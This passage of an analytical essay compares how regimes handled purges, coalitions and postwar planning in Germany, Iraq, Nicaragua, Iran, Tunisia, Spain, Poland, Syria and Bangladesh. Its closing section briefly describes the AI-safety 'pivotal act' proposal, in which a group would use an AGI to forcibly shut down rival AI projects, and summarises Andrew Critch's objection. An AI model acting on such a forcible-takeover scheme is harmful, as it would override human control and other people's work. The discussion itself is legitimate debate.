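The German purge was much less thorough in practice. In the American zone, more than 13 million adults filled in questionnaires about their past, and over 3 million were found liable to proceedings. In 1946 the Americans passed the cases to tribunals staffed by Germans, which mostly dealt with minor cases first and classed most of the people they judged as mere "followers". By the time many of the serious cases came up, the Americans wanted to finish and the penalties were light. A 1951 law gave most dismissed civil servants a right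 to return. Historians later commissioned by the justice ministry found that 90 of the 170 lawyers in its leading posts between 1949 and 1973 had belonged to the Nazi Party. Jonathan Powell, Tony Blair's chief of staff, told the Iraq Inquiry that the Americans had gone too far in Germany too and had to reverse the policy.

The many officials who returned included judges and prosecutors with Nazi pasts. They were slow to pursue Nazi crimes, and many murderers were never tried. But the returning officials did not restore the Nazi regime.

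In Japan, the occupiers purged about 210,000 people, or about 0.3 percent of the population. By Pfiffner's highest estimate, the purge in Iraq reached about 0.4 percent, so its size alone can't explain why it went so badly. The two purges differed more in whom they removed. About four in five of those purged in Japan were military officers, and fewer than 2,000 were civil servants. General Douglas MacArthur governed through the existing Japanese government, so the ministries kept working. Nearly everyone purged could return to public life by 1952. Nobusuke Kishi, whom the Americans had imprisoned as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957.

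The Allies abolished the German and Japanese armies as completely as Bremer abolished Iraq's, and neither country had an insurgency. But German soldiers had surrendered in their millions and given up their weapons, and Japan's own army and navy ministries demobilised their forces before closing. In Iraq the soldiers had scattered, many with their rifles, and no ministry was left to register or pay them. When West Germany created a new army in 1955, a civilian board individually examined each candidate for colonel or above, whereas Bremer had presumed Iraqi officers of those ranks guilty.

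The three occupations also differed in many other ways. Germany and Japan had suffered total defeat, whereas Saddam was still in hiding when Bremer signed his orders. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty after ten years and Japan after nearly seven, while the formal occupation of Iraq lasted just over a year. Germany and Japan had both held competitive elections before their dictatorships, received large amounts of American aid, and feared the Soviet Union. Iraq's purge fell mainly on Sunni Arabs, while the purges in Germany and Japan did not fall mainly on one religious community. Three countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

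Comparing the Soviet and western zones of Germany rules out some other explanations, because both began with the same defeat and the same Nazi past. The purge was more thorough in the Soviet zone, especially among judges and prosecutors, but their replacements went on to serve another dictatorship. Who controlled the zone mattered more to the kind of government that followed than how thorough the purge was.

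### Nicaragua under an old commander

In Nicaragua, by contrast, the old rulers kept much of their power. In February 1990 Violeta Chamorro, the candidate of fourteen opposition parties, defeated President Daniel Ortega, whose left-wing Sandinista movement had governed since the revolution of 1979. A civil war between the Sandinistas and US-backed rebels had exhausted the country. Chamorro left Ortega's brother Humberto in command of the army, and the Sandinistas also kept influence over the police and courts. An amnesty protected their members from prosecution, and they kept much of the property they had taken from the state.

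Luis Rivas and Benjamin Gedan argue in *What Nicaragua Teaches Us About Saving Venezuela’s Democracy* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that these choices reduced the immediate danger but allowed Ortega to rebuild his party. He returned to the presidency after the 2006 election. His government killed protesters in 2018 and later arrested opposition candidates, priests and business leaders, including one of the two authors. Rivas and Gedan think the failure to reform the country's institutions best explains the return of dictatorship.

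The army's part in Daniel Ortega's return to power is unclear. Humberto Ortega gave up his command in 1995, and the army shrank to a fraction of its wartime size. When Daniel Ortega lost the elections of 1996 and 2001, the army did not install him by force. A deal with Arnoldo Alemán, Chamorro's successor, who wanted protection from corruption charges, brought him back. The deal lowered the vote needed to win in the first round from 45 percent to 35 percent for a candidate with a five-point lead. Ortega won with 38 percent against a divided opposition. Under the old rule he would have faced a second round, which he might well have lost.

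New leaders in Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which Rivas and Gedan mention, also tried to reassure the armed forces, and those countries remained democracies. In Chile, the former dictator Augusto Pinochet commanded the army until 1998. Keeping an old commander is therefore not enough to bring a regime back. Nicaragua was more vulnerable because Sandinista influence extended to the courts as well, and two party leaders could together change the election rules.

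It is also hard to say that Chamorro was wrong to keep the Sandinista officers. If she had dismissed them in 1990, the civil war might have resumed. Nicaraguans instead had about sixteen years of elected government under three presidents.

### Trials and vetting

Prosecution seems to offer an alternative to dismissing or keeping all the old officials, because a court can punish only the guilty. *When Bad Rulers Go, Do Their Families Face Justice* (allAfrica, 2026) summarises Michael Asiedu's study of what happened to ruling families after a change of leader in Angola, Gabon, Senegal, Egypt, Tunisia and The Gambia. Some relatives went to prison, courts convicted others in their absence, and others faced asset freezes or sanctions. The outcome depended partly on divisions within the ruling elite and partly on pressure from foreign governments, especially those that controlled assets abroad.

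These proceedings did not necessarily change how the countries were governed. In Angola, President João Lourenço allowed the prosecution of a son of his predecessor, José Eduardo dos Santos. The son received a five-year sentence for fraud in 2020. One court overturned the conviction, another restored it, and Lourenço eventually pardoned him. The party that has governed since independence stayed in power throughout. The case showed that the dos Santos family had lost its protection, but not that the courts could act against a sitting president.

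Tunisia went further by trying former officials and members of the security forces as well as the family of Zine Ben Ali, and by adopting a new constitution in 2014. These measures did not prevent Kais Saied's power grab in 2021, and Asiedu concludes that punishing past rulers and restraining present ones are separate tasks. The study covers only six countries and has no comparison group of countries that left the former ruler's family alone, so it can't show whether trials help or hurt on average. But it shows that a conviction is poor evidence of reform, particularly when the new president belongs to the same party as the defendant.

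Vetting means judging officials individually on their fitness for public office. The International Center for Transitional Justice studied the Iraqi purge in unusual detail, with access to the commission's staff and records. Its report *A Bitter Legacy* (2013) recommends vetting people for their conduct rather than their rank, under clear criteria, for a limited time, and with leaders who represent the whole population and don't depend on elections. It also advises governments without reliable data to start with a smaller programme while they collect it. According to Terrill, Barbara Bodine, an American ambassador who worked in Baghdad in 2003, had pointed out before the purge began that some senior Baathists had committed no crimes while some junior ones had committed serious ones.

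### Who should go, and who should stay on the payroll

Judging everyone by conduct is fairer than judging by rank, but much slower. If a commission could decide 50 cases a day, it would need 100 working days for 5,000 people and almost three years for 35,000. The German tribunals had millions of cases and ended up clearing most people to get through them. So a new government probably has to use rank to decide whom to suspend first, and conduct to decide who loses a job permanently. Suspended officials should keep some pay. In Iraq, the occupation authorities withheld officials' pay before anyone had reviewed their conduct, and the people who ran the appeals did not want to grant them.

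Soldiers are a more urgent problem than teachers because they can fight. The experience of Iraq and Libya suggests paying them individually if they register and hand in their weapons, while a new command decides whom to recall. Iraq's soldiers waited two months for money, while Libya's fighters were paid through commanders who used the money to keep their brigades together.

A few institutions need new leaders even if most of their staff remain. These include the army, the secret police, the senior courts and the election authority, whose leaders could restore the old rulers to power or block their return. In Nicaragua, thousands of Sandinista clerks and teachers could probably have kept their jobs without much danger if party leaders had been unable to control the courts and the electoral rules.

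None of the five countries tried this whole combination, so the evidence for it is pieced together from different cases. Selective dismissal also requires personnel records, honest judges and a working pay office, and a country that has all three probably has better prospects anyway. Where they are missing, as in Tripoli in 2011, a government can't choose between a broad purge and a narrow one until it has a force that will carry out its decision.

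## Case comparisons: winners who fought, took over or shared power

After a ruler falls, the people who brought him down have to decide how to deal with his officials and with each other. The results have ranged from one-party rule in Iran to the army's return to power in Egypt and a constitution in Spain that has lasted almost fifty years. Eight cases show where the coalitions broke and what kept a few together.

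### France and Iran: one faction takes everything

The French coalition of 1789 included lawyers and other commoners elected to the Estates-General, liberal nobles, parish priests, the Paris crowd and peasants in revolt against their lords. Within months the new National Assembly had abolished feudal privileges and adopted a declaration of rights. Most deputies expected to keep the king under a constitution. The coalition divided early over the Church, when the Assembly required priests to swear an oath to the new order and about half of the parish clergy refused. The king tried to flee in June 1791, France declared war on Austria the following April, and the monarchy fell that August.

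On 2 June 1793, armed Parisians surrounded the Convention, the republic's elected assembly, and forced it to arrest 29 deputies of the Girondin faction. Their Jacobin rivals then governed through emergency committees and postponed their own democratic constitution until the end of the war. During the Terror, courts had about 17,000 people executed, and a civil war in the west killed many more.

The fall of the Jacobin leader Maximilien Robespierre in July 1794 ended the Terror, but later governments kept overriding the voters. A decree accompanying the constitution of 1795 required two-thirds of the new legislature to be sitting deputies. When royalists did well in the 1797 elections, the government called in troops and annulled the results in about half the country. A year later it excluded left-wing winners. In November 1799 General Napoleon Bonaparte's soldiers drove out the legislature,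 and by then few people had much reason to defend the constitution.

In Iran, liberals, communists, left-wing Islamists and bazaar merchants had joined Ruhollah Khomeini's clerical network against the shah. Khomeini appointed a liberal prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, in February 1979, but a Revolutionary Council full of Khomeini's allies held the real power. At the end of March, voters approved an Islamic republic that nobody had yet defined. In May, Khomeini created the Revolutionary Guards because he did not trust the shah's army.

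The first draft of Iran's new constitution contained no supreme clerical ruler, and Khomeini was willing to put it straight to a referendum. Liberals and leftists insisted that an elected assembly debate it first. Clerics won most of the seats and rewrote the draft to place a senior religious jurist above the elected government. The secular parties had asked for the more democratic procedure, and as a result they lost the best constitution they were going to be offered.

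The turning point came in November 1979, when students seized the American embassy and Khomeini backed them. Bazargan resigned within two days. Parliament removed the first elected president, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, in June 1981, and the authorities then executed thousands of opponents, many from an armed Islamist group that had helped bring down the shah. The communist party had supported Khomeini throughout, and he tolerated it until 1983.

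War helped the winning faction in both France and Iran by letting it treat rivals as traitors. But war can't be the whole explanation for Iran, since Bazargan was out of office ten months before Iraq invaded. The Guards seem more important, because they gave Khomeini's faction its own armed force almost from the start, while the French politicians who called in soldiers had to rely on generals to provide them.

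### Why governments born in revolution last

Iran's regime has survived for 47 years, which is normal for a revolutionary regime. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way compare it with other dictatorships since 1900. They define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with mass mobilisation and the collapse of the state, followed by a forced transformation of society. Only 20 of some 355 dictatorships grew out of one. The uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia do not count because the state survived, and Poland's transition does not because it was peaceful.

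*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, a statistical study by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, estimates that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes last at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other dictatorships. In any given year, revolutionary regimes are about a fifth as likely to break down. The difference remains after controlling for income, growth, oil and the type of dictatorship.

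Levitsky and Way trace the pattern to radical measures, such as seizing land or suppressing a religion, that provoke powerful enemies at home and abroad. This often leads to a civil or foreign war, which destroys some of the new regimes, including the Khmer Rouge. A regime that survives the war emerges with a united leadership, a large and loyal security force, and no organised rivals left in society. This protects it well against splits at the top, coups and mass protest, the main ways dictatorships fall.

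With only twenty cases, each one changes the result by five percentage points. Seven of the regimes on the list fell within thirty years, so 65 percent lasted longer than that. The published figure of 71 percent probably leaves out Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, where revolutionary governments lasted only a few months. Still, the gap between 65 and 19 percent is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain. Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, because a movement that was united and well armed from the start would be more likely both to win its war and to rule for decades afterwards.

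Individual rulers are also safer if they overthrew a whole regime. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) examined how 773 non-democratic leaders took and lost power between 1950 and 2016. Leaders who had replaced a regime by force were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who came to power in an irregular reshuffle among insiders. Sudduth and Bell argue that a forcible takeover shows potential challengers how strong the new ruler's supporters are, while a mere claim of strength could be a bluff.

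The estimated protection applies only against outsiders who would have to fight the ruler's supporters, such as rebels, crowds or officers planning to replace the regime. These rulers are no safer from assassins, foreign armies or plotters in their own circle. The estimate also does not compare them with all other rulers. The protection fades, and after eight or nine years it is no longer statistically detectable. Most of these rulers were not revolutionaries. Of the 139 who had replaced a regime, 108 led coups, 27 led rebellions and 4 led protest movements, although the protection was about the same for coup leaders as for the others.

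A display of strength that deters challengers for eight years can't explain why some regimes last seventy. Levitsky and Way's account fits the longer period better, since a loyal army and the absence of rivals can outlive the founder. Sudduth and Bell's data also can't separate rulers whose display of strength deterred challengers from rulers who were strong enough to defeat those who attacked.

### Stability as a bad result

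A stable government can still do great harm, although governments and investors often treat stability as a sign that a transition has worked. China's revolutionary government was stable in 1960, in the middle of a famine it had caused that killed tens of millions of people. Its enemies had already lost the organisations and weapons they would have needed to remove it. Levitsky and Way also find that revolutionary governments are nearly twice as likely as other governments to be involved in a war.

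Revolutionary dictatorships last nearly 40 years on average and others about 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, a summary of the statistical study. If opponents of a ruler help a revolutionary movement take power and it turns out to be just as brutal, they can expect to wait about 25 years longer for another chance than they would under an ordinary dictatorship. The character of the strongest group in a coalition therefore matters much more when the old army is likely to collapse.

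Revolutionary regimes that tolerate their rivals can lose power sooner, to the public's benefit. Levitsky and Way place Nicaragua among the revolutions that accommodated their opponents and proved less stable. The Sandinistas allowed rival parties and newspapers to survive, which made their defeat in the 1990 election possible. Most Nicaraguan voters chose that outcome, although a researcher studying regime survival would count it as a breakdown.

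Even a destructive revolution may do some good in the very long run. Levitsky and Way cite the sociologist Barrington Moore's argument that the French Revolution helped democracy by destroying classes and institutions that blocked it. Any such benefit was slow to arrive, since France did not get a lasting democratic republic until the 1870s.

### Egypt: the army lets go and comes back

Egypt's state survived the 2011 uprising. Young activists, trade unionists, liberals and the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest Islamist movement, filled the squares, but the generals forced Hosni Mubarak out, suspended the constitution and took over the government.

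The generals and the Brotherhood then supported a timetable that put elections before a new constitution. Many liberals wanted the opposite order, because they expected the Brotherhood to win and write the rules. Islamist parties took about 70 percent of the seats in the lower house. The Brotherhood had promised not to run for president, but changed its mind. In June 2012, two days before the final round of the presidential election, the constitutional court, whose judges had been appointed under Mubarak, ordered the lower house dissolved. The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, then won the presidency with 52 percent of the vote.

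In November 2012, Morsi decreed that the courts could not review his decisions, which turned a quarrel into a crisis. He said he was protecting the transition from Mubarak's judges, who had just dissolved an elected chamber of parliament. But his opponents saw a president whom neither parliament nor the courts could check. Liberals and Christians had walked out of the assembly drafting the constitution, and the Islamists finished the draft without them.

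Huge protests followed in June 2013. On 3 July Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the defence minister Morsi had appointed, removed him from office with the approval of several prominent liberals. Six weeks later security forces killed at least 817 people while clearing one protest camp in Cairo, by Human Rights Watch's count. Sisi has been president since 2014, and the liberals who welcomed the coup soon lost their freedom to organise.

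In Egypt, the Brotherhood and the liberals each came to see the other as a greater danger than the army. Morsi acted as though his narrow victory entitled him to govern alone. But even if he had compromised, the generals might have found another occasion to return to power, because they had kept their command, their businesses and their allies in the courts. Egypt's history doesn't show whether sharing power would have kept them out, because no civilian government there tried it for long enough.

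### Tunisia: ten years of compromise

Tunisians tried to share power after their 2011 revolution. A commission that included opposition parties, unions and civic groups drew up the election law that year. It used proportional representation, which made it difficult for one party to dominate. The Islamist party Ennahda won 89 of the 217 seats in the constituent assembly and governed with two secular parties.

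The assassination of two left-wing politicians in 2013 nearly ended Tunisia's transition to democracy. Four organisations, led by the main trade union federation, brokered a deal under which Ennahda handed the government to independent ministers and the assembly finished the constitution. The coup in Egypt that July had given Ennahda's leaders a strong reason to compromise. In January 2014 the assembly approved the constitution by 200 votes to 12. It also rejected a ban on candidates from the old regime. Later that year a party with many of Ben Ali's former officials won the parliamentary election, and it brought Ennahda into its government.

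The weakness was that Tunisia's parties never finished setting up the constitutional court, which could decide whether a president's emergency powers should continue after 30 days. Parliament had to choose four of the court's members by a two-thirds majority, and in seven years the parties agreed on only one. As a result, there was no constitutional court to stop President Kais Saied when he suspended parliament on 25 July 2021.

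Many Tunisians cheered. Incomes had stagnated, unemployment was high, and the pandemic was killing large numbers of people. Governments that relied on broad agreement had also avoided painful economic decisions, and voters who disliked the results couldn't turn to a main opposition party because the main parties from both sides were governing together. Compromise had kept the peace between the parties but left an opening for a politician who attacked all of them. Saied replaced the constitution in 2022, after a referendum in which only about 30 percent of the electorate voted.

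### Spain and Poland: losers who accepted the result

Spain's transition began inside the dictatorship. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, appointed Adolfo Suárez, a former official of the ruling movement, as prime minister. Suárez persuaded Franco's parliament to approve free elections, by 425 votes to 59. Many deputies expected to keep their careers, and they had some reason to, since Suárez's new party won the first election in 1977.

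He legalised the Communist Party before that vote, although many generals objected. In return, the communists accepted the monarchy and the national flag. An amnesty in October 1977 freed political prisoners and protected Franco's officials from prosecution. Seven politicians, including a former Franco minister and a communist, then drafted a constitution that nearly nine in ten voters approved in 1978.

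The most dangerous moment came in February 1981, when armed Civil Guards took the lower house of Spain's parliament hostage and a general sent tanks into Valencia. The king ordered the army to stay in barracks, most commanders obeyed, and courts sent the leaders to prison. The Socialists won the election of 1982 and took office without trouble.

The settlement had serious gaps. None of the seven drafters was a Basque nationalist, the main Basque party told its supporters to abstain, and the separatist group ETA killed more people in the first years of democracy than it had under Franco. Families of the dictatorship's victims also got no trials.

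Poland's communist government, unable to repair the economy, bargained with Solidarity, a trade union movement that could not overthrow it. In talks that ended in April 1989, the government agreed to legalise Solidarity and hold elections. The communists and their allies would receive 65 percent of lower-house seats, and everyone could compete for the rest and for a new senate. Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 in the senate.

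The result wrecked the communists' plan to stay in charge. Two small parties that had always voted with them changed sides, and in August Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became prime minister. But he left the defence and interior ministries to communist generals until mid-1990, and the communist leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, became president. Former communists won the 1993 parliamentary election and gave up power after losing in 1997, knowing by then that they had a reasonably good future in the new system.

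Poland's Law and Justice party later attacked the 1989 deal as a corrupt bargain that had let communists keep their influence. The party governed from 2015 to 2023 and brought much of the judiciary under political control. The deal kept the army out of politics and elections competitive for more than three decades, but it did not keep the courts independent for that long.

### Syria two years after Assad

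Ahmed al-Sharaa's Islamist-led rebels entered Damascus on 8 December 2024, as the army collapsed and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. In January 2025 rebel commanders named al-Sharaa interim president and dissolved the old army, parliament and ruling party. A constitutional declaration in March 2025 set a five-year transition and let him appoint a third of the new parliament, with local electoral bodies choosing the rest.

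The parliament met for the first time on 12 July 2026. Zahran (2026), in *Komparse oder Mitspieler*, considers its chances of becoming an independent force not very good, though its members have already clashed with the government and are cautiously seeking more room to act. There is still no drafting committee or timetable for a permanent constitution, according to ANHA's *Syria's permanent constitution* (2026). ANHA is a Kurdish news agency and may be biased, since Kurdish politicians are in dispute with Damascus, but a committee or timetable would be hard to keep secret.

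The turning point so far was the defeat of the strongest rival force. In January 2026 a government offensive took most of the territory of the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, which then agreed to join the state's institutions (Dalatey, 2026, *Syrians brave winter cold to celebrate two years since Assad's fall*). Their commander, Mazloum Abdi, is now a presidential adviser and speaks of Kurds helping to shape the country's future "for the first time in Syria's history" (Naharnet, *Syria president vows to rebuild country, two years after Assad's fall*). He may mean it, but he entered this partnership after losing a war.

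Al-Sharaa's takeover of Syria is probably a political revolution rather than a social one by Levitsky and Way's definition, since the new government has not tried to remake society by force on the scale of Iran or China. They think regimes that come out of political revolutions are often robust too. Sudduth and Bell's estimates suggest that al-Sharaa has some protection from rebels and crowds until about 2033, but none from assassins, foreign states or his own commanders.

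In a Gallup poll from July and August 2026, 60 percent of Syrians said that the conflict to remove Assad had done more good than harm, according to ABC News' *In Syria, joyful crowds mark 2 years since Assad's fall* (2026). But 77 percent were dissatisfied with their standard of living, up from 43 percent in 2011. The poll also could not include people killed in the war or its aftermath. About 1.86 million refugees have returned from neighbouring countries, while more than 100,000 people have fled to Lebanon from sectarian violence since Assad fell.

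The poll is unusually direct evidence on whether removing Assad made things better, because its respondents lived through it. But it measures their relief that Assad, whose prisons had harmed a vast number of families, is gone, rather than the quality of the government that replaced him. That relief can sustain support for a new government for some years, even if it gives up no power.

### Bangladesh and the winners of elections

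Bangladesh drafted new constitutional rules before it held an election. Student-led protests drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina into exile in August 2024, and an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus set up 11 reform commissions. According to The Daily Star's *Citizens have already answered the ‘amendment or reform’ question* (2026), talks with about 30 parties then produced the July National Charter in October 2025. Its proposals included a ten-year limit for prime ministers and an upper house of parliament. On 12 February 2026, nearly 69 percent of voters backed constitutional reform in a referendum held alongside the parliamentary election.

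After the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won the election, the agreement began to break down. BNP members declined to take the oath for a council that was to carry out the reforms (IANS, *Bangladesh*, 2026). The government wants to amend the constitution through parliament instead. The opposition alliance, led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, insists on the council (Hossain, *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh's Constitution*, 2026).

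The BNP argues, reasonably, that the constitution already has an amendment procedure, which an unelected interim government probably could not replace by presidential order. The party also says it will carry out every agreed provision of the Charter (The Daily Star's *Opposition misleading people over July Charter*). But it had recorded its dissent from some of the proposals, which leaves plenty of room to argue about what "agreed" covers. The BNP now holds a parliamentary majority and is deciding how much to limit the power of such majorities.

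By early December a special parliamentary committee had met 11 times and hoped to report by the end of the month, according to *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026). No opposition member had joined. Hasina's party, the Awami League, had no part in this because the interim government had banned its activities and it could not contest the election. It is too early to call the transition a failure, because the government and opposition both say they want major reform and are arguing mostly in committees and at rallies.

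Election winners elsewhere have similar trouble. *Lessons in Democratic Renewal* (Emmons and Warren, 2026) examines Bangladesh, Brazil, Hungary, Poland, South Korea and Sri Lanka, which all turned back toward democracy after a period of decline but have not yet returned to their earlier levels of democracy. Serbia may be the next country to turn back, since a list of first-time candidates backed by student protesters defeated President Aleksandar Vučić's party in October 2026.

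Emmons and Warren advise new governments to prepare before the election, start with reforms that people can feel, and explain what is taking longer. Hungary's new government began renovating hospitals almost at once. Tunisia's experience supports this advice, because disappointment with living standards helped Saied. But the autocrat lost in all six countries, so comparing them can't show whether quick results keep him from returning. Emmons and Warren say the effects of Hungary's early measures are not yet known.

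A defeated elected autocrat also leaves behind judges and officials who hold their posts under laws his parliament passed, a legal problem that a fallen junta usually does not create. If the new government respects every appointment, they can block its programme for years, as judges and a hostile president have done in Poland. If it pushes them aside, it sets a precedent for the next government to do the same.

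### What the lasting settlements had in common

Spain and Poland shared three features that people often recommend to other countries: guarantees for the losers, rules agreed before the first election, and armed forces that accepted the new government. Several less successful transitions had at least one of these features.

| | Guarantees for the losers | Rules agreed before the first election | Armed forces |
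|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | amnesty, careers in the new system | election rules yes, constitution afterwards | mostly obeyed the king in 1981 |
| Poland | reserved seats, presidency, two ministries | yes, though unequal | under communist ministers until 1990 |
| Tunisia | no ban on old officials | election rules yes, constitution afterwards | obeyed the president in 2021 |
| Egypt | for the army only | no | independent of elected leaders |
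| Bangladesh | none for the Awami League | yes, now in dispute | accepted an elected government |
| Syria | posts for some former rivals | no popular election yet | under the interim president |
| Iran | almost none | no | Guards loyal to Khomeini |
| France | none that lasted | changed by each faction | used by governments, then by Napoleon |

A guarantee seems to work only when the people who receive it would do worse by breaking the deal. The Polish communists, who had a ruined economy and could no longer expect Moscow to rescue them by force, kept their bargain even when it went badly for them. Egypt's generals had excellent guarantees under Morsi's constitution, which required the defence minister to be an officer and gave parliament little say over the military budget. They overthrew him about six months after it took effect. They could take everything back without unacceptable losses,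 and Gulf monarchies promised them $12 billion within days of the coup.

Agreed rules failed in Tunisia even though almost the whole assembly had voted for them, and they are in trouble in Bangladesh after a referendum. Both agreements depended on later action by politicians who had less reason to cooperate once they were in office, which is the commitment problem again. Tunisian parties could block any judge they disliked, and the BNP could decline an oath. Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting up the court or council before the election, or by naming someone to fill the seats if parliament misses a deadline.

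Fair rules were not essential at the start either. Poland's first election was openly rigged in the communists' favour, while the vote that gave Iran's clerics control of the constitution followed a procedure their rivals had demanded. It may matter more whether the losers expect another chance to win. Spanish socialists and Polish ex-communists both won power a few years after losing an election. But that expectation is not enough to protect a democracy, since Tunisia's failed even though elections had changed its government twice after 2011.

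Tunisia also shows that an army's obedience to civilian leaders can be used against parliament. Its army was small, had never ruled, and obeyed the elected president, as advocates of civilian control recommend. In July 2021, soldiers blocked the gates of parliament, which helped President Saied to close it. In Spain in 1981, the king had used his authority over the army to save parliament. Civilian control protects a settlement only if someone other than the commander-in-chief can rule that his orders are illegal and the officers will follow that ruling.

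Spain and Poland also had advantages that negotiators could not have created. They were richer than Egypt or Tunisia, and their politicians wanted to join a European community that admitted only democracies. Spain's leaders also remembered a civil war that had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and few on either side wanted another. These conditions may explain both why the two countries reached agreements and why those agreements lasted. A country without them would have no good reason to expect the same result from copying the amnesty, the round table and the election law.

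## What the record offers to plans for the aftermath of a contest

People who expect to win a contest can prepare for what comes after it. The Allies began planning the occupation of Germany two years before it surrendered, and the US State Department began planning for Iraq after Saddam about a year and a half before the invasion. More recently, writers on AI have asked what should happen after someone defeats a dangerous AI system or uses one to take control. They have no past cases of this kind, so they have to argue from the history of other contests or from first principles.

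### Planning for Germany

Colonel Irwin Hunt, who ran the American military government in the Rhineland after the First World War, wrote in a 1920 report that the army should train officers in civil administration during peacetime instead of waiting for its next occupation. The government didn't consider this a proper job for soldiers. But the Army War College kept teaching Hunt's report, and in 1940 the army published a manual on military government that drew on it, as Reese (2012) recounts in *Lighting the Eclipse*. Ziemke (1975), in *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946*, considers this early work in some ways more significant than the later plans for Germany itself, because the army had accepted that it needed the skill before it had territory to govern.

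In May 1943 the British general Frederick Morgan, who was also preparing the invasion of France, had his staff plan for a sudden German collapse like that of 1918. The detailed version they finished that autumn called for 25 divisions but did not cover how to govern Germany or what to do with disarmed German soldiers. As they looked more closely, the planners found more problems, and by April 1944 they had 72 studies under way. By August they thought the job would take nearly 40 divisions. The final plan, Operation Eclipse, came out in November 1944, followed by detailed memoranda on subjects such as disarmament, labour and displaced people (McCreedy 1995, *Planning the Peace*).

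The planners had to do much of this without instructions. *Program for Germany*, a chapter of an official American army history, finds that the Allied governments were slow throughout the war to decide what they wanted. McCreedy thinks the drafts helped, because officers used them to raise questions that politicians had been avoiding.

Some of the plan's main assumptions were wrong. The planners expected the fighting to end on a definite day and the occupation to begin then. But American troops entered their first German village nearly eight months before the surrender, and commanders applied the plan area by area behind the moving front. The planners had also expected to find working local governments. These had collapsed, HistoryNet notes, and three million hungry forced labourers in the American zone overwhelmed the relief organisations.

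The economic policy was a bigger mistake. The American directive of April 1945, which the document archive GHDI reproduces as *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces*, limited German production to the needs of the occupation troops and a basic livelihood for the population. The United States abandoned this plan in 1947 for a policy of recovery, and the change probably explains part of West Germany's later success.

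The practical material was more useful. Officers who had never run a town had a handbook, procedures and trained military government teams to call on. General George Patton's Third Army was following the plan before headquarters confirmed that it was in force.

### Planning for Iraq

The State Department's Future of Iraq Project brought together more than 200 Iraqi lawyers, engineers, doctors and other experts. They held 33 meetings between July 2002 and April 2003 and produced 13 volumes of papers, which Hassen (2006) summarises in *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project*. The lawyers warned that criminals might kill and loot right after Saddam Hussein's fall. The group on democracy wanted to purge the Baath Party, but warned that former members, especially soldiers, could become a danger if they had no work. The economists wanted electricity restored immediately,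 because water, jobs and Iraqis' opinion of the occupiers depended on it. Many participants told the Americans to prepare for a stay of five to ten years.

The project also had large gaps. Its papers include more than 200 pages on justice after the dictatorship but only six on education, and the group on refugees never met. RAND's *After Saddam* points out that the project was never really a plan, since nobody ranked the tasks or decided who would carry them out.

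Officials could have turned it into one. But the Defense Department, which took formal charge of postwar Iraq in January 2003, suspected the State Department of listing problems to undermine the case for war. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had the project's leader, Tom Warrick, removed from the new reconstruction office. A senior defence official later admitted that the project had been "mostly ignored", according to Hassen, though an occupation official in Baghdad called it "our bible".

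The American government prepared thoroughly for a humanitarian emergency in Iraq, with refugees short of food, water and medicine. The emergency never came, because the war was short and left supply networks largely intact. Otherwise, senior officials assumed that they would win decisively, that Iraqis would welcome them, and that the ministries and police would keep working. They planned to cut the force to two divisions, or 30,000 to 40,000 troops, by the autumn. Reese recounts that an American officer on the Kuwaiti border asked an aid contractor about the plan for policing, and they found that the officers and the contractor had each assumed the other knew it.

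In March 2003 the staff of the National Security Council recommended removing about 25,000 full members of the Baath Party, close to the number Paul Bremer later expected to dismiss. But under the staff's plan, no one would have lost his job for party membership alone, each person could have argued to keep his job, and the occupiers would not have carried out further rounds of removals. About a month after Baghdad fell, Bremer's new authority took over from the office that was supposed to turn this guidance into a working policy.

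### Whether the planning made a difference

Although the two efforts had different results, Reese finds that in both, national leaders gave vague guidance and planners expected a rapid return to civilian rule. He thinks the main difference is that in the 1940s the studies reached the staff writing the occupation plan, while in 2003 the agencies mostly did not share their work.

Troop numbers are a rival explanation. Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues compared seven American missions, from Germany to Afghanistan, in *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003). They found that missions with enough troops met little violent resistance, and that only those with few troops relative to the population saw significant casualties. The book came out before anyone knew how the Iraqi insurgency would develop, so the finding isn't just hindsight. But seven cases are too few to separate the effect of troop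 numbers from that of a total defeat like Germany's.

People who plan in detail can also find out how many troops they need. The planners for Germany raised their estimate by more than half in under a year. The officials who expected to hold Iraq with two divisions never seriously tested that number against a bad scenario.

RAND accepts that nobody can prove what better planning would have achieved in Iraq, but thinks it highly likely that the country would have been more manageable. That seems right for the first months, when soldiers could have stopped the looting, but it is much less clear that any plan could have produced a stable democracy. The lesson most likely to apply to other contests is that a correct forecast helps little unless somebody has the job, the means and the permission to act on it.

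### Proposals for one decisive act

Some people who worry about AI hope to end the danger with a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to put humanity on a safer course. In the most disputed version, the first group to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people) uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Supporters argue that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that someone will probably build one if the other projects continue.

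Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, broadly accepted both premises in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) but rejected the conclusion. He argued that the leading group doesn't have to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who may then help regulate the technology. Critch thought humanity should have a way to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI companies to plan to build it.

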